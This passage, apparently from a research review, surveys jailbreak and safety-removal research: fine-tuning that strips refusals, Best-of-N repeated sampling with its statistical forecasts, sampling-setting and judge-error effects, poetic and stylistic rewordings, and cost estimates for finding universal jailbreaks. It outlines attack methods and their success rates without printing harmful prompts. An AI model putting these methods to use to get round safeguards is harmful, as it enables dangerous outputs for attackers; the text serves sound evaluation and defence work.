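Retraining a model slightly and asking again tests more directly whether safety training deleted a capability. Pelrine and colleagues' result on GPT-4 combines two findings. Mixing 15 hostile falsehoods about Hillary Clinton into more than two thousand harmless examples biased the model against her but did not broadly remove its safeguards. The broad loss came from training on 100 safe answers, many to provocative questions. GPT-4 then gave maximally harmful replies to 71.2% of test requests, up from 0.8%, when the researchers also phrased the requests to encourage compliance.

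Those 100 answers contained no dangerous instructions, so GPT-4 must have already known the content of its harmful replies or made it up. Another model that Pelrine and colleagues trained on harmless data scored 80.8% with the encouraging phrasing and 3.5% without it, so a tester who asked only plain questions would have judged it nearly safe.

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), a separate study, reports that fine-tuning on harmful examples bypassed GPT-4's protections with about 95% success, and the retrained model nearly matched the original on standard benchmarks. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) found the same weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1. These models refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning, but afterwards all four scored above 80% on StrongREJECT,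 a test of how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Across more than thirty versions of the attack, even the request refused most often was answered seven times, so safety training did not seem to have removed the capability for any category of harm.

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), extended this work to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The method puts a jailbreak in both the training examples and the later requests. Fine-tuning a hosted model on 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. On two small open models, ten harmful examples were sometimes enough to remove nearly all refusals. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell somewhat.

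Results like these are hard to explain if safety training deletes the capability, but the evidence has gaps. StrongREJECT gives high scores to convincing answers whether or not they would work, and general knowledge scores are weak evidence of what a model knows about weapons. Success with fine-tuning also doesn't prove that a prompt could do the same. Murphy and colleagues report that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning. This hints at a shared weakness, but it rests on few data points. They also point out in *Illusory Safety* that a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the hosted models.

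### What no prompt can supply

A model can only answer a prompt using what it knows, what it can work out, and what the prompt contains, so the surest way to keep a fact out of reach is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents.

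The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about harmless biology, used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, they scored near chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, and restored the biology knowledge. The same text did not restore it in the filtered models because they had not learned it in pretraining.

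Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to about one billion parameters, then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to restore the original skill at predicting medical papers. At the largest size, the attacker needed only 0.1 million tokens to undo filtering alone. Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining, by regularly taking a training step that made medical documents harder to predict, raised this to 2.1 million. With an unlearning method applied after pretraining, the figure was 0.15 million.

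The gap between 300 million and 0.1 million overstates how much the studies disagree. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which may improve as the model relearns vocabulary and style, before it recovers the facts. Glarou and Jaggi also let the attacker use whichever training settings worked fastest. Even their better defence could be broken with about 0.01% as much text as was used in pretraining, so neither result makes a model safe from someone with the weights and a good dataset. The dataset is harder to get than the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the harmless biology dataset and tests they used.

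An attacker who has only a text box can exploit a different weakness in filtering by supplying the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An attacker who can paste in the missing passage already has it, and gains only the model's help in using it. A provider could also make use of this property by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library for trusted users only.

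Filtering training data also seems to remove knowledge but not harmful tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with a criminal can arise from almost any text. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a more capable model might use the general science left in its training data to reconstruct part of what the filter removed.

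### Defences built on the wrong picture

Blocking the names and phrases of known jailbreak personas is the natural defence for someone who believes attackers are summoning a hidden self. It catches people who copy an old prompt, but an attacker can describe the same character without naming it, or use no character at all. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, an attack's success depends on how strongly the whole text favours the bad part of the mixture, and any number of texts can do that.

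Treating refusal as proof that a capability has been removed leads to more serious mistakes. A company may report a high refusal rate as though it measured what the model can do, then offer fine-tuning or publish the weights on that basis. Murphy and colleagues recommend testing models both before and after safety training, and assessing risk as if the model will help with any request as well as it can.

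The view that safety training only makes a capability unlikely can also mislead. A provider may reduce the rate of harmful answers to one in a million on ordinary prompts and forget that attackers send different ones. Or it may assume that every dangerous capability is present but suppressed, and withhold a model because of a capability the model never had.

### What would settle it

To tell whether safety training deleted a capability or suppressed it, a developer would need two versions of a model, one that saw the dangerous material in pretraining and then had safety training, and one that never saw it. The developer would fine-tune both on the same small dataset. If the safety-trained model regains the capability much sooner than the other model learns it, safety training left most of it intact. The filtered model is an essential control because fine-tuning sometimes teaches new abilities.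 Marks and colleagues cite work in which small models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch through fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of filtering with circuit breaking is close to this experiment, at a small scale and for one subject. Only a few companies could afford it at the scale of current commercial models, and experts would have to check whether the recovered answers were correct.

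A separate test is needed to measure whether prompts can elicit the capabilities that fine-tuning recovers. It requires running the strongest available prompt attacks on the same model with the same requests, and having the same experts judge the answers.

To support the mask picture, researchers would need a different kind of evidence. They would have to find the same goal repeatedly under jailbreaks that share no wording, and it would have to be a goal that the Assistant doesn't have and that doesn't come from stories about AI.

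## What repeated attempts and sampling settings add

If safety training makes a harmful answer unlikely without removing it, the simplest attack is to ask again and hope for a luckier draw.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, without rewording them or adding any jailbreak. With one answer per request, no answer counted as a success. They then collected 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. Half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

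### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated attack that relies on repeated attempts and needs only black-box access. A program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends it, and uses a judge model to check whether the answer is harmful. It repeats this until it gets a harmful answer or has made N attempts.

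"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if the answer contained information relevant to the request, even if incomplete, and the researchers checked the judge's positive verdicts by hand. The attack success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in the original wording, had worked for 0.6% of requests. Providers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but later work still builds on the way success rose with the number of attempts.

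Hughes and colleagues found that the curve roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text models. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

This attack benefits from randomness in both the prompt changes and the model's sampling. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates randomness in sampling. The success rate on text models fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, the smallest drop, and by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest. Resending an unaltered request 500 times at temperature 0 helped very little. Most of the attack's success therefore came from changing the prompt,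 and a provider that removed the randomness from its model's answers would still have been vulnerable.

Prompts that had succeeded usually failed when resent at temperature 1, producing harmful answers only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern that distinguished these prompts from the ones that had failed. The underlying requests differed much more consistently in difficulty. Those that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

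### Why the success rate slows down

Differences between requests explain much of the curve. If each request has its own fixed probability θ of succeeding on any one attempt, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. ASR@N is one minus the average of this probability over all requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The average then has an exact form:

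1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β)Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When N is large, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

The parameter α describes the hardest requests. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the success rate climbs slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) A tester who has already made n attempts at each request can use the measured ASR@n to eliminate the constant in front:

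ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested their method, SABER, on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, and the worst was about 6. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. If a request fails all 100 attempts, the simpler method predicts that it will never succeed.

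Suppose ASR@100 is 20% and α is 0.3. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the share of unbroken requests by (1/10)^0.3, or about 0.5. That share falls from 80% to 40%, so ASR@1000 is about 60%. If every request were equally vulnerable, the unbroken share would be 0.8^10, or 11%, and ASR@1000 would be about 89%. The formula is an approximation that somewhat overestimates ASR when β is large, as it is here. The exact Beta calculation gives about 53%, which is even further below 89%.

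The gap arises because the easy requests succeed within the first 100 attempts. The remaining requests are harder on average than the original set, so the next 900 attempts achieve less than the first 100 would suggest. Testers will overestimate the attacker if they assume that all requests are equally vulnerable, and underestimate the attacker if they assume that requests that resisted the first 100 attempts will never succeed.

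This also explains why the better of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. If one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, and another works 5% of the time on every request, the first succeeds more often with a single attempt, but the second overtakes it at the seventh. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they attacked GPT-4.1-mini. Random changes to the text did worse at first than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a request), but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

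Repeated attempts can also change which defence lets fewer requests through. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a separate classifier with SAGE, a defence that instructs the protected model to assess a request before answering it. On the open model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier 95.6%. Over 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, however, SAGE let through 12 requests and the classifier 10. The classifier's failures were concentrated on a few requests; if they had been spread evenly, nearly every request would have got through at least once. The counts are too close to show that the classifier is better, but the experiment does show that the share of attempts stopped is a poor guide to how many requests will eventually succeed.

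### How far the forecasts reach

The Beta distribution is convenient but may not describe the hardest requests correctly. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked two small open models with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests. The share of requests still unbroken fell faster than a power law, under which every tenfold increase in attempts would reduce it by the same factor. The exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred.

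Biroli proposes a different distribution, in which the logarithm of the success chance roughly follows a bell curve and extremely hard requests are rarer than under the Beta distribution. When fitted to 100 variations and extended to 10,000, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta. If Biroli is right, SABER's forecasts will overstate that share at very large N.

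The two studies differ in how far ahead they forecast and in what they tested. Feng and colleagues forecast tenfold ahead, using text-only attacks on two models, one of them commercial. Biroli forecast a hundredfold ahead, and that test used open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the weights, though a smaller test with changed characters gave similar results. SABER has good support for tenfold forecasts, but its accuracy for hundredfold forecasts remains an open question.

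Neither distribution allows for requests that can never succeed. Under the stricter labels in Biroli's experiments, up to 43 of the 400 requests never yielded a harmful answer. Even after 10,000 failures, a request's chance of success could be one in a million or exactly zero. Hughes and colleagues suggested that Best-of-N might eventually jailbreak any request, but they were extrapolating from the trend.

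### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A provider may test a few thousand prompts before release and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate failures that a small test would miss.

One method starts from a prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal every time in a short test may still have a one in ten thousand chance of producing that behaviour. The prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities carry much of the risk, so the method looks at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

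If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is −log(−log p). For the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The line implies that −log p for the highest-scoring prompt falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

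Suppose, for illustration, that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the chance is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The test on the first 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answers.

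Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the chance of particular harmful outputs from Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not to set an exact limit. The forecasts also depend on which ten prompts score highest in the sample.

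The same probabilities give the chance that a whole deployment will produce at least one failure:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An attacker who sends a million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one, even though each prompt is of little use if sent only once.

The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so Jones and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive. Real attackers read the answers and change their approach, which can lead them to kinds of prompts that the test never sampled. The forecast therefore covers only further prompts like those in the test, and a provider needs a separate test for attackers who adapt.

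### Sampling as part of a search

Many attacks search for a better prompt over hundreds of steps and then take a single answer from the model. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) kept these searches but sampled many more answers to the prompts they produced. This raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computing, or matched the original success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computing.

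Sampling more answers is worthwhile for an attacker because each one takes little compute. One step of prompt search used as much compute as drawing 35 to 392 extra answers, depending on the method. Most searches also did little to improve the prompt, so some of their apparent progress probably came from sampling more answers along the way. Even the most effective search mainly reduced refusals, and the answers were no more harmful than before when the model complied.

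The number of answers sampled also changed how models ranked. Gemma 3 1B looked more robust than Llama 3.1 8B when Beyer and colleagues sampled one answer, and less robust when they sampled 50. Several of the searches they tested require the model's weights, so the computing figures do not apply to someone who has only a text box, but the advice to sample more answers does if the provider allows it.

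### When a setting makes an answer impossible

More attempts help an attacker only if the chance of success is above zero, and a token that top-k or top-p excludes has no chance of being sampled.

Suppose a model gives a 95% chance to a token that starts a refusal and 1% to one that starts a harmful answer. With top-p at 0.9, the refusal token alone reaches the threshold, so the software discards every other token and the attacker never gets the harmful opening, however many times they send that prompt. With top-k at 20, the harmful opening stays available if it is among the 20 most likely tokens, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get it.

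A model can begin with a refusal and then comply, so blocking one opening does not make harmful answers impossible. For a given prompt and sampling setting, an answer is impossible only if the cut-off excludes at least one of its tokens at the position where it would appear. To rule out a harmful goal, the cut-off must exclude every answer that would achieve it. The guarantee also ends when the attacker changes the prompt, because a new prompt changes the token probabilities.

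Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, built a system that searches directly for harmful answers. Given a model, a prompt and sampling settings, it checks whether any harmful answer has a probability above a threshold. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem. The system first samples ten answers in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations, using a judge model to choose which unlikely branches to follow. It needs the model's token probabilities, so it is more a tool for testers than a realistic attack on a hosted service.

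On Llama 3.1 8B, the program found harmful answers for more than 90% of 128 prompts with every top-k setting tested (5, 10 and 20). It found far fewer with top-p because, as the example above shows, top-p leaves few alternatives when a model gives a refusal high probability. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, however unlikely some of them are.

At Llama 3.1 8B's default settings, the program found a harmful answer for 31 prompts and ran out of its ten minutes on another 89, where a longer search might have found one. It finished the search for only eight prompts, and the judge counted none of their answers above the threshold as harmful. For thirty prompts, the program found no harmful answer under the default settings but found one under every alternative that Lin and colleagues tried, which suggests that developers may be fitting safety training to the settings they test with.

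The threshold compares the probability of one harmful answer with that of a typical answer of the same length, so these results do not show how many attempts an attacker would need. An answer that the search can find may still be too rare for anyone to draw by chance. Not every model is as fragile as Llama 3.1 8B, either. On a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for disturbances to its internal activations, the program found no harmful answers under the default settings. With top-k at 5, it found them for only 2.3% of prompts.

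### The mixed evidence on temperature

A higher temperature should help attackers, since they depend on unlikely tokens. Some experiments support this. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attack success rates generally rose with temperature, steeply above 0.8 on one benchmark. Wider top-p and top-k settings had milder effects. Beyer and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from Llama 3.1 8B and found that success peaked near a temperature of 1.0. Above that, the model's answers became too incoherent to be useful to an attacker.

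Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that the target model's temperature had no consistent effect on attack success. They tested four attacks on five open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed success rates by at most 18 percentage points. Some attacks did better at low temperatures and others at high ones.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the attackers in the experiments faced different tasks. Monteuuis and colleagues mostly started from prompts already selected by an attack because they worked. For such a prompt, a harmful answer may be the most likely one, so extra randomness can as easily prevent it as produce it. An attacker who keeps resending a prompt that the model normally refuses depends entirely on unlikely answers, and at temperature 0 will get nearly the same refusal each time. Best-of-N falls in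 between because it changes the prompt on every attempt. Monteuuis and colleagues also used an evaluation set of only ten prompts, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

In Biroli's measurements, part of each request's resistance fell as the temperature rose while another part stayed the same, which may be another reason for the weak effect. A formula that treated all the resistance as sensitive to temperature made errors about four to seven times as large as those of a formula that separated the two parts.

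### Mistakes by the judge

A judge that occasionally mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one has another chance to do so with every attempt. If it is wrong about 1% of harmless answers, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. Unless someone checks the answers judged harmful, a success rate that rises with the number of attempts may partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

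When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request, they measured a success rate of 50% with a judge model and 100% with a check for stock refusal phrases. Some of the answers that the phrase check counted as successes were incoherent or unrelated to the request. For attacks in little-used languages, the same check gave a success rate of 96.0%, against 2.7% from the judge model. Nguyen and colleagues also read 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

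Judge models make mistakes too. Biroli had people label 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with only 14% of the "harmful" verdicts from one widely used judge on the smaller model, and with 79% of the "harmful" verdicts from another. Biroli's conclusions about the shape of the curve held under both judges, but the success rates depended heavily on the choice of judge.

Monteuuis and colleagues studied a different fault, inconsistent verdicts from judge models. A judge model also samples its words, so at temperatures above 0 it can give different verdicts on the same answer. They compared the usual practice of accepting one harmful verdict with a stricter rule that required ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. It made no difference with the judge at temperature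 0, but at temperature 1 it lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points compared with temperature 0. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack that takes several conversation turns.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts overstate attack success. This holds under their stricter rule, which requires the judge to call an answer harmful ten times in a row. But that rule also rejects many real successes, because a judge that recognises a truly harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that published success rates are unstable than that they are too high by any particular amount. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes the instability, but the judge can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

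### One success or a steady supply

How much protection a low success rate gives depends on how many successful answers the attacker needs. Suppose a prompt works 20% of the time. An attacker who wants a single document and can make 20 attempts has a 99% chance of getting it. But if the attacker has built the model into an automated process with ten steps that must all work first time, the chance of success is about one in ten million.

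Retries change this if failed steps can be detected. Each step then takes five attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 50. Code that either runs or crashes is easy to check, so an unreliable jailbreak may do little more than slow its user down.

For other goals, the attacker may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake. ASR@N does not account for this difficulty, because it counts a request as broken if the judge accepts any of the N answers. An attacker without the judge's knowledge might get 99 wrong procedures and one right one, with no safe way to find out which is right. For that attacker, the share of correct answers among those that look correct matters more than the chance that at least one answer is correct.

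Testers should therefore match the measure to the attacker. ASR@N suits an attacker who needs only one answer and will recognise it. For an attacker who needs dependable output, the share of attempts that succeed with a fixed prompt is more informative. Best-of-N's winning prompts scored only 15% to 46% on that measure.

### What defenders gain from limits

Limiting an attacker's attempts reduces their success rate proportionally less than it reduces the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 50% on GPT-4o within 100 attempts and 89% within 10,000. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 41% and 78%. Reducing the limit from 10,000 attempts to 100 would have lowered the success rate by a little under half, because the attack succeeds on easier requests in fewer attempts.

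The cap gives far more protection against hard requests. A request with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt succeeds 1% of the time within 100 attempts and 63% of the time within 10,000. If a provider has trained its model most thoroughly against the worst harms, a cap therefore gives the most protection against those harms. A cap is harder to enforce, because the provider has to recognise that many different prompts, possibly from several accounts, pursue the same goal. A cap on each user also does not reduce the total number of prompts that a deployment receives, and the failures that Jones and colleagues forecast depend on that total.

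Fixing the sampling settings stops users from looking for ones under which the safety training fails, such as the alternative settings that defeated it on Lin and colleagues' thirty prompts. It also lets the provider test the exact settings it will use. But fixed settings can still be permissive. The top-p minimum of 0.99 that Amazon lists for Claude Fable 5 would still allow an opening with a 2% chance, if it were the most likely alternative to a refusal.

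A provider could also remove the randomness only where it helps attackers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that first checks whether the model's most likely answer begins as a refusal. If it does, the user gets that refusal, so an attacker gains almost nothing by resending the prompt. Otherwise, the model samples at a high temperature as usual, and honest users keep the variety they would lose at temperature 0.

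Zhang and colleagues show why the safety decision in particular should not be random. Under SAGE, the model assesses the request and answers it in a single draw, so every retry gives the attacker a new assessment as well as a new answer. Across four models, turning off sampling produced a larger proportional reduction in the attack's success against SAGE than against the undefended model, by 29 to 82 percentage points. For a defence that took its verdict from a separate model with fixed settings, the difference was −5 to 25 points. These results are for an attacker who repeats one prompt. An attacker who changes the prompt each time can still get a different verdict, even from a judge with no randomness.

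## What rewording the request adds, and what it costs to find

Resending a prompt gives an attacker another draw from the same probabilities, while rewording it changes them. A model that refuses a request every time in one form may therefore answer it almost every time in another.

The usual explanation dates from 2023, when Wei and colleagues named two weaknesses in safety training. The first, "competing objectives", arises because a model is trained to be helpful and coherent as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other goals. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle, so the model may follow a harmful request written in a form it was never trained to refuse. Developers can add any particular form to the training data once they know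 about it, but no complete list of forms exists.

### What a manipulation changes

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, collects 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, 21 add something that makes compliance more likely, 17 convert text into another form, and 6 are follow-up messages. Grouping such techniques by what they change in the text the model reads helps with threat modelling, because that determines the access an attacker needs.

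Some rewordings change the framing by presenting the request as part of a story, a role or an unfinished document, so that refusing would mean abandoning the task. They mainly exploit competing objectives, and the attacker needs only a text box.

Other rewordings change the request's form, through an encoding, a translation, an unusual style or an image of the text. These exploit the limited coverage of safety training, and may also get past filters that look for familiar wording. The target model must still be able to understand the request. Timm and colleagues allowed only one conversion per attack because models tend not to understand text that has been converted several times.

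An attacker can also change the conversation history. Many APIs let developers supply earlier turns, so an attacker can invent turns in which the model has already complied. Someone using a chat website has to build up a real history one message at a time.

The last group relies on claims of authority. Models generally give more weight to a system prompt than to a user's message, and sometimes do the same for the results of software tools. Anyone can type a false claim of permission in a message, but writing to the system prompt or tool results usually requires API access.

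### Poetry as a test of form

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the effect of form alone. They used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, into verse while keeping each request's aim. They then sent each prose and verse version once to 25 models from nine providers, with default safety settings. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and human annotators checked a sample of 600.

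The attack success rate was 8.1% for prose and 43.1% for verse. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, which drew unsafe answers 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 and GPT-5 nano to none. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on 35% of these poems but on only 5.5% of the machine-written ones. The two sets cover different requests, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who had tested Opus 4.1 only with automatic rewrites would have underestimated the risk from an attacker who writes poems by hand.

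Bisconti and colleagues call poetry "universal" because it worked across model families and kinds of harm, but they set no minimum success rate. They also define unsafe answers broadly, so willing engagement with a harmful request can count even if the answer contains nothing usable. They say their rates are probably a lower bound because they labelled conservatively, but also note that judge models tend to label too many answers unsafe. The difference between prose and verse is more reliable than either rate because the same judges assessed both.

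The experiment changed more than the form of the requests. The rewrites also used metaphor and imagery, and a poem frames a request as literature. Bisconti and colleagues did not test whether metre, metaphor or framing had the most effect.

Their results offer some support for mismatched generalization. On the converted requests, success rose with model size in the GPT-5 family, from 1.5% for nano to 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full model. The researchers suggest that small models may fail to recognize the request in a poem. But the three Gemini 2.5 models, which also differ in size, all scored between 64% and 67%, so size is at most part of the explanation.

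In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, the same research group (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five other styles, literary and scholarly, and tested them on 31 models. Plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and rewritten ones about 55%. Anthropic's models again did best, failing 16.7% of the time, while OpenAI's failed about 42% of the time.

Both figures are much higher than the same companies' rates for verse. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different sets of models. The newer prompts also included an analytical task whose answer would contain the harmful material, so they exploited both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described. Even so, a provider could not have used its models' resistance to machine-written poetry to predict how they would handle these styles.

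### Searching through combinations

These success rates do not measure how much an attacker would have to spend to find a rewording that works. Timm and colleagues estimated this in July 2026 for the flagship models of four companies.

The researchers took most of their building blocks from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Because providers patch the exact prompts that circulate, they wrote new versions based on the same ideas. The blocks combine into more than 10^8 attacks, too many to test, so they drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) assembled another 500 from the blocks that tend to work.

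Each attack was a template into which the researchers could insert any harmful request. They had 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tested an attack on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least four, they tested it on 24 more, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tested it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. An attack succeeded on a request only if three automated evaluators found that the answer complied, addressed the request, and contained enough of the harmful content that a full answer would include.

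| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search | Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists | 0 |

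The last column shows how much the wording mattered. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro plainly for each item ten times, it complied with one of the 360 requests. With a suitable template, it complied with at least three quarters of the requests across a whole domain.

Expertise made the search far more efficient. Of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5, 77% were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert's advantage was mostly in exploiting weaknesses that random search had also found. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

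Most of the "universal" jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, and none worked in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, but the technical report contradicts this, listing no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 from either search. All four services blocked most plain biological requests before the model could answer, which may explain the difference.

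The evaluators probably undercounted successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, the evaluators had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that scored 75% would actually have succeeded on about 98% of requests. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

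### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The total cost was therefore roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and can stop searching after finding it.

An appendix to the report estimates what that attacker would spend. The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise confirms it on about a hundred. The expected cost is roughly

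price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success

The formula also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks. In the four domains where random search succeeded, this attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the quick first test, the cost would rise to $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

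For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, there were no successes to put into the formula. Timm and colleagues instead used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share r of all possible attacks were universal, a random sample of n attacks would contain none of them with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

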